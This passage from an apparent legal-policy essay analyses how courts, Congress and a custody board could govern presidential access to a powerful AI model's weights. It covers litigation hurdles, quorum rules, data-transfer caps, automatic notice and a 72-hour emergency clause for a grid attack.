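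The company that owns the model would be a better plaintiff than the dismissed members because it could show harm to itself, since a copy of its most valuable secret would be about to leave the vault. Judge Richard Leon refused an emergency order to Ward Brehm, whom the old board had picked to run the African Development Foundation, because Brehm had shown harm to the agency but not to himself. Organisations harmed by Marocco's decisions at the agency later persuaded Leon that Marocco's appointment was unlawful, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Rural Development Innovations Limited v. Marocco* (2026). But that ruling came more than a year after the appointment, and Leon rejected part of their challenge to what Marocco had done in the job.

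### Secrets, war and deference

These cases were about grants, labour disputes, copyright and interest rates. A case about a military AI system would be harder to bring and would take courts longer to decide.

The government can refuse to produce evidence that would reveal military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over the crash of a bomber carrying secret equipment. The Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report even from the judge. Secrecy can also prevent a case from starting. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court turned away lawyers and journalists challenging a surveillance law because they couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their own conversations. People whose messages the military searched with the model would face the same obstacle.

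Under the political question doctrine, judges decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the President or Congress. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington relied on the doctrine to dismiss a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed. A court would probably also decline to decide whether the military needed the model. But the Supreme Court held in 2012, at an earlier stage of the Jerusalem passport case, that judges must decide whether a statute is valid, even if it concerns foreign affairs. Whether two acting members can make up a quorum is likewise an ordinary legal question for judges, who can answer it from public documents.

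Even a judge who takes the case will hesitate to overrule officers about military needs. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted whale-protection limits that lower courts had put on the Navy's sonar training, largely because it deferred to the Navy's account of how the limits would harm readiness. Such deference hurts a challenger most early in the case, when a judge has to weigh the harm to each side before anyone has tested the evidence.

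It has limits, though, and courts can move quickly. In October 2025 a trial judge temporarily blocked President Trump's deployment of the National Guard in Illinois three days after the state sued, and in December the Supreme Court declined to let it go ahead. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after the government's first filing, and the steel seizure case took eight weeks. But even the three-day ruling took about 160 times as long as the copying would.

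A late victory would also achieve less than Aviel's. A judge can void a dismissal and reinstate the official, but couldn't erase what the military had learned by using the system. The judge could order the Pentagon to delete its copy of the weights, but would largely have to trust the Pentagon's word that no other copy existed. By then the Senate might have confirmed new members who approve the access properly.

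### What would have changed Monday night

The statute's worst flaw was letting the engineer issue credentials on the word of anyone who claimed to be the board. If the lock had required digital signatures from three Senate-confirmed members, the acting members could not have opened the vault on the spot after four of the five were fired.

Congress would also have to stop the board from loosening its own rules. Bednar and Phillips find that Congress tends to write quorum rules that protect deliberation, while commissions prefer rules that let them keep working when seats are empty. After President Trump removed all but one member of the agency that supervises credit unions, the agency announced that its one remaining member was a quorum. Bednar and Phillips also argue that dismissals that leave an agency without a quorum may be unconstitutional, because they stop the President from carrying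 out the law. The Supreme Court is unlikely to agree so soon after *Slaughter*.

A slow connection would also help. If the vault's hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the model could still send more than 150,000 words of answers every second. Copying two terabytes would take 23 days, which is longer than the 15 days Cook waited for her first ruling. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying out the drives, so the files on them would have to be useless without the members' keys.

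Measures to delay a handover gain time only if someone outside the building knows it is under way. The statute could require the vault's computers to notify the company, the courts and the congressional committees whenever a member's key is cancelled or a large transfer begins. The notice needn't mention any target or capability. It should go out automatically, because a dismissed official may fear prosecution for disclosing secrets.

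### A real attack

Now suppose Congress has made those changes, and early one January morning a foreign government cuts power to three American states. The President orders the board to let military engineers use the model to find and repair the flaw in the grid's control software. Within an hour, four board members are on a secure line. Three of them refuse because they believe the attackers would steal the weights through the connection. They still refuse after the chief engineer tells them, correctly, that the model can work inside the vault and send out only the repairs.

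At 3:40 a.m. the President dismisses the three members who refused. Only two remain, and the lock requires three signatures. That rule kept the vault shut on Monday, but it now also keeps the power off, because nobody in the country can lawfully give approval. The Senate can't be expected to confirm replacements by morning. Between January and early October 2025, 15 federal commissions spent at least a month without a quorum, some because of dismissals and others because members' terms had expired.

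Going to court wouldn't help the President either. Chief Justice Roberts acted within a day in April 2025, but two lower courts had already heard that dispute. A judge handling an overnight emergency request would have to choose between two technical opinions about a network the judge had never heard of.

Protection like Cook's would weaken the President's position. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court set no minimum time for an official to reply, so a President might allow only an hour. But an honest mistake about network security probably wouldn't meet the Court's threshold for cause, so the three officials might win their jobs back weeks after the power came back on.

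The President would therefore be tempted to name acting members anyway, and would have a better argument for it than on Monday. O'Connell accepts that such a power may exist if a defence secretary dies suddenly in wartime and no statute provides a replacement. This President created the vacancies, which weakens the comparison, but few people would raise that objection during a blackout. If the engineers then broke the lock, the public would probably thank them, and a later President with a much weaker justification could cite their action as a precedent.

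The statute would be better if it gave the custodian a lawful way to comply with such an order. Congress has done something similar for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, where two members are a quorum for six months after vacancies reduce the commission to two. The custody board's version could let any one confirmed member, or the chief engineer if no member would agree, carry out a written presidential order for 72 hours. Credentials issued this way would connect the model only to power, water and other essential systems that Congress had listed beforehand, and wouldn't let anyone copy the weights or retrain the model.

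A dishonest President could invoke the same clause on Monday by announcing an attack. The President would then get three days of access to the control software of power stations, but not the copy or the private messages. Even this is dangerous, because a flaw that the model finds for repair can also be used to break in. The President might also declare a new emergency every 72 hours, so an extension should require either a restored quorum or approval from a judge who has read the log of the military's requests.

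The clause would sometimes be too narrow. The attack might come through a system that wasn't on the list, or the only way to stop it might be to disable computers abroad. Letting the President add systems to the list during an attack would solve the first problem, but it would also let the President add a store of private messages. Congress could allow additions except systems that hold communications or run elections. Some attack will eventually come through one of those, and the defenders would then have to do without the model until a judge or a quorum agreed.

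Public notice needs different timing in the two cases. Announcing that the military is using the model on the grid might help the attacker, so leaders of both parties in Congress could be told at once and the public after the 72 hours. A notice that the President has dismissed three members would help an enemy very little, so it should go out immediately in both cases.
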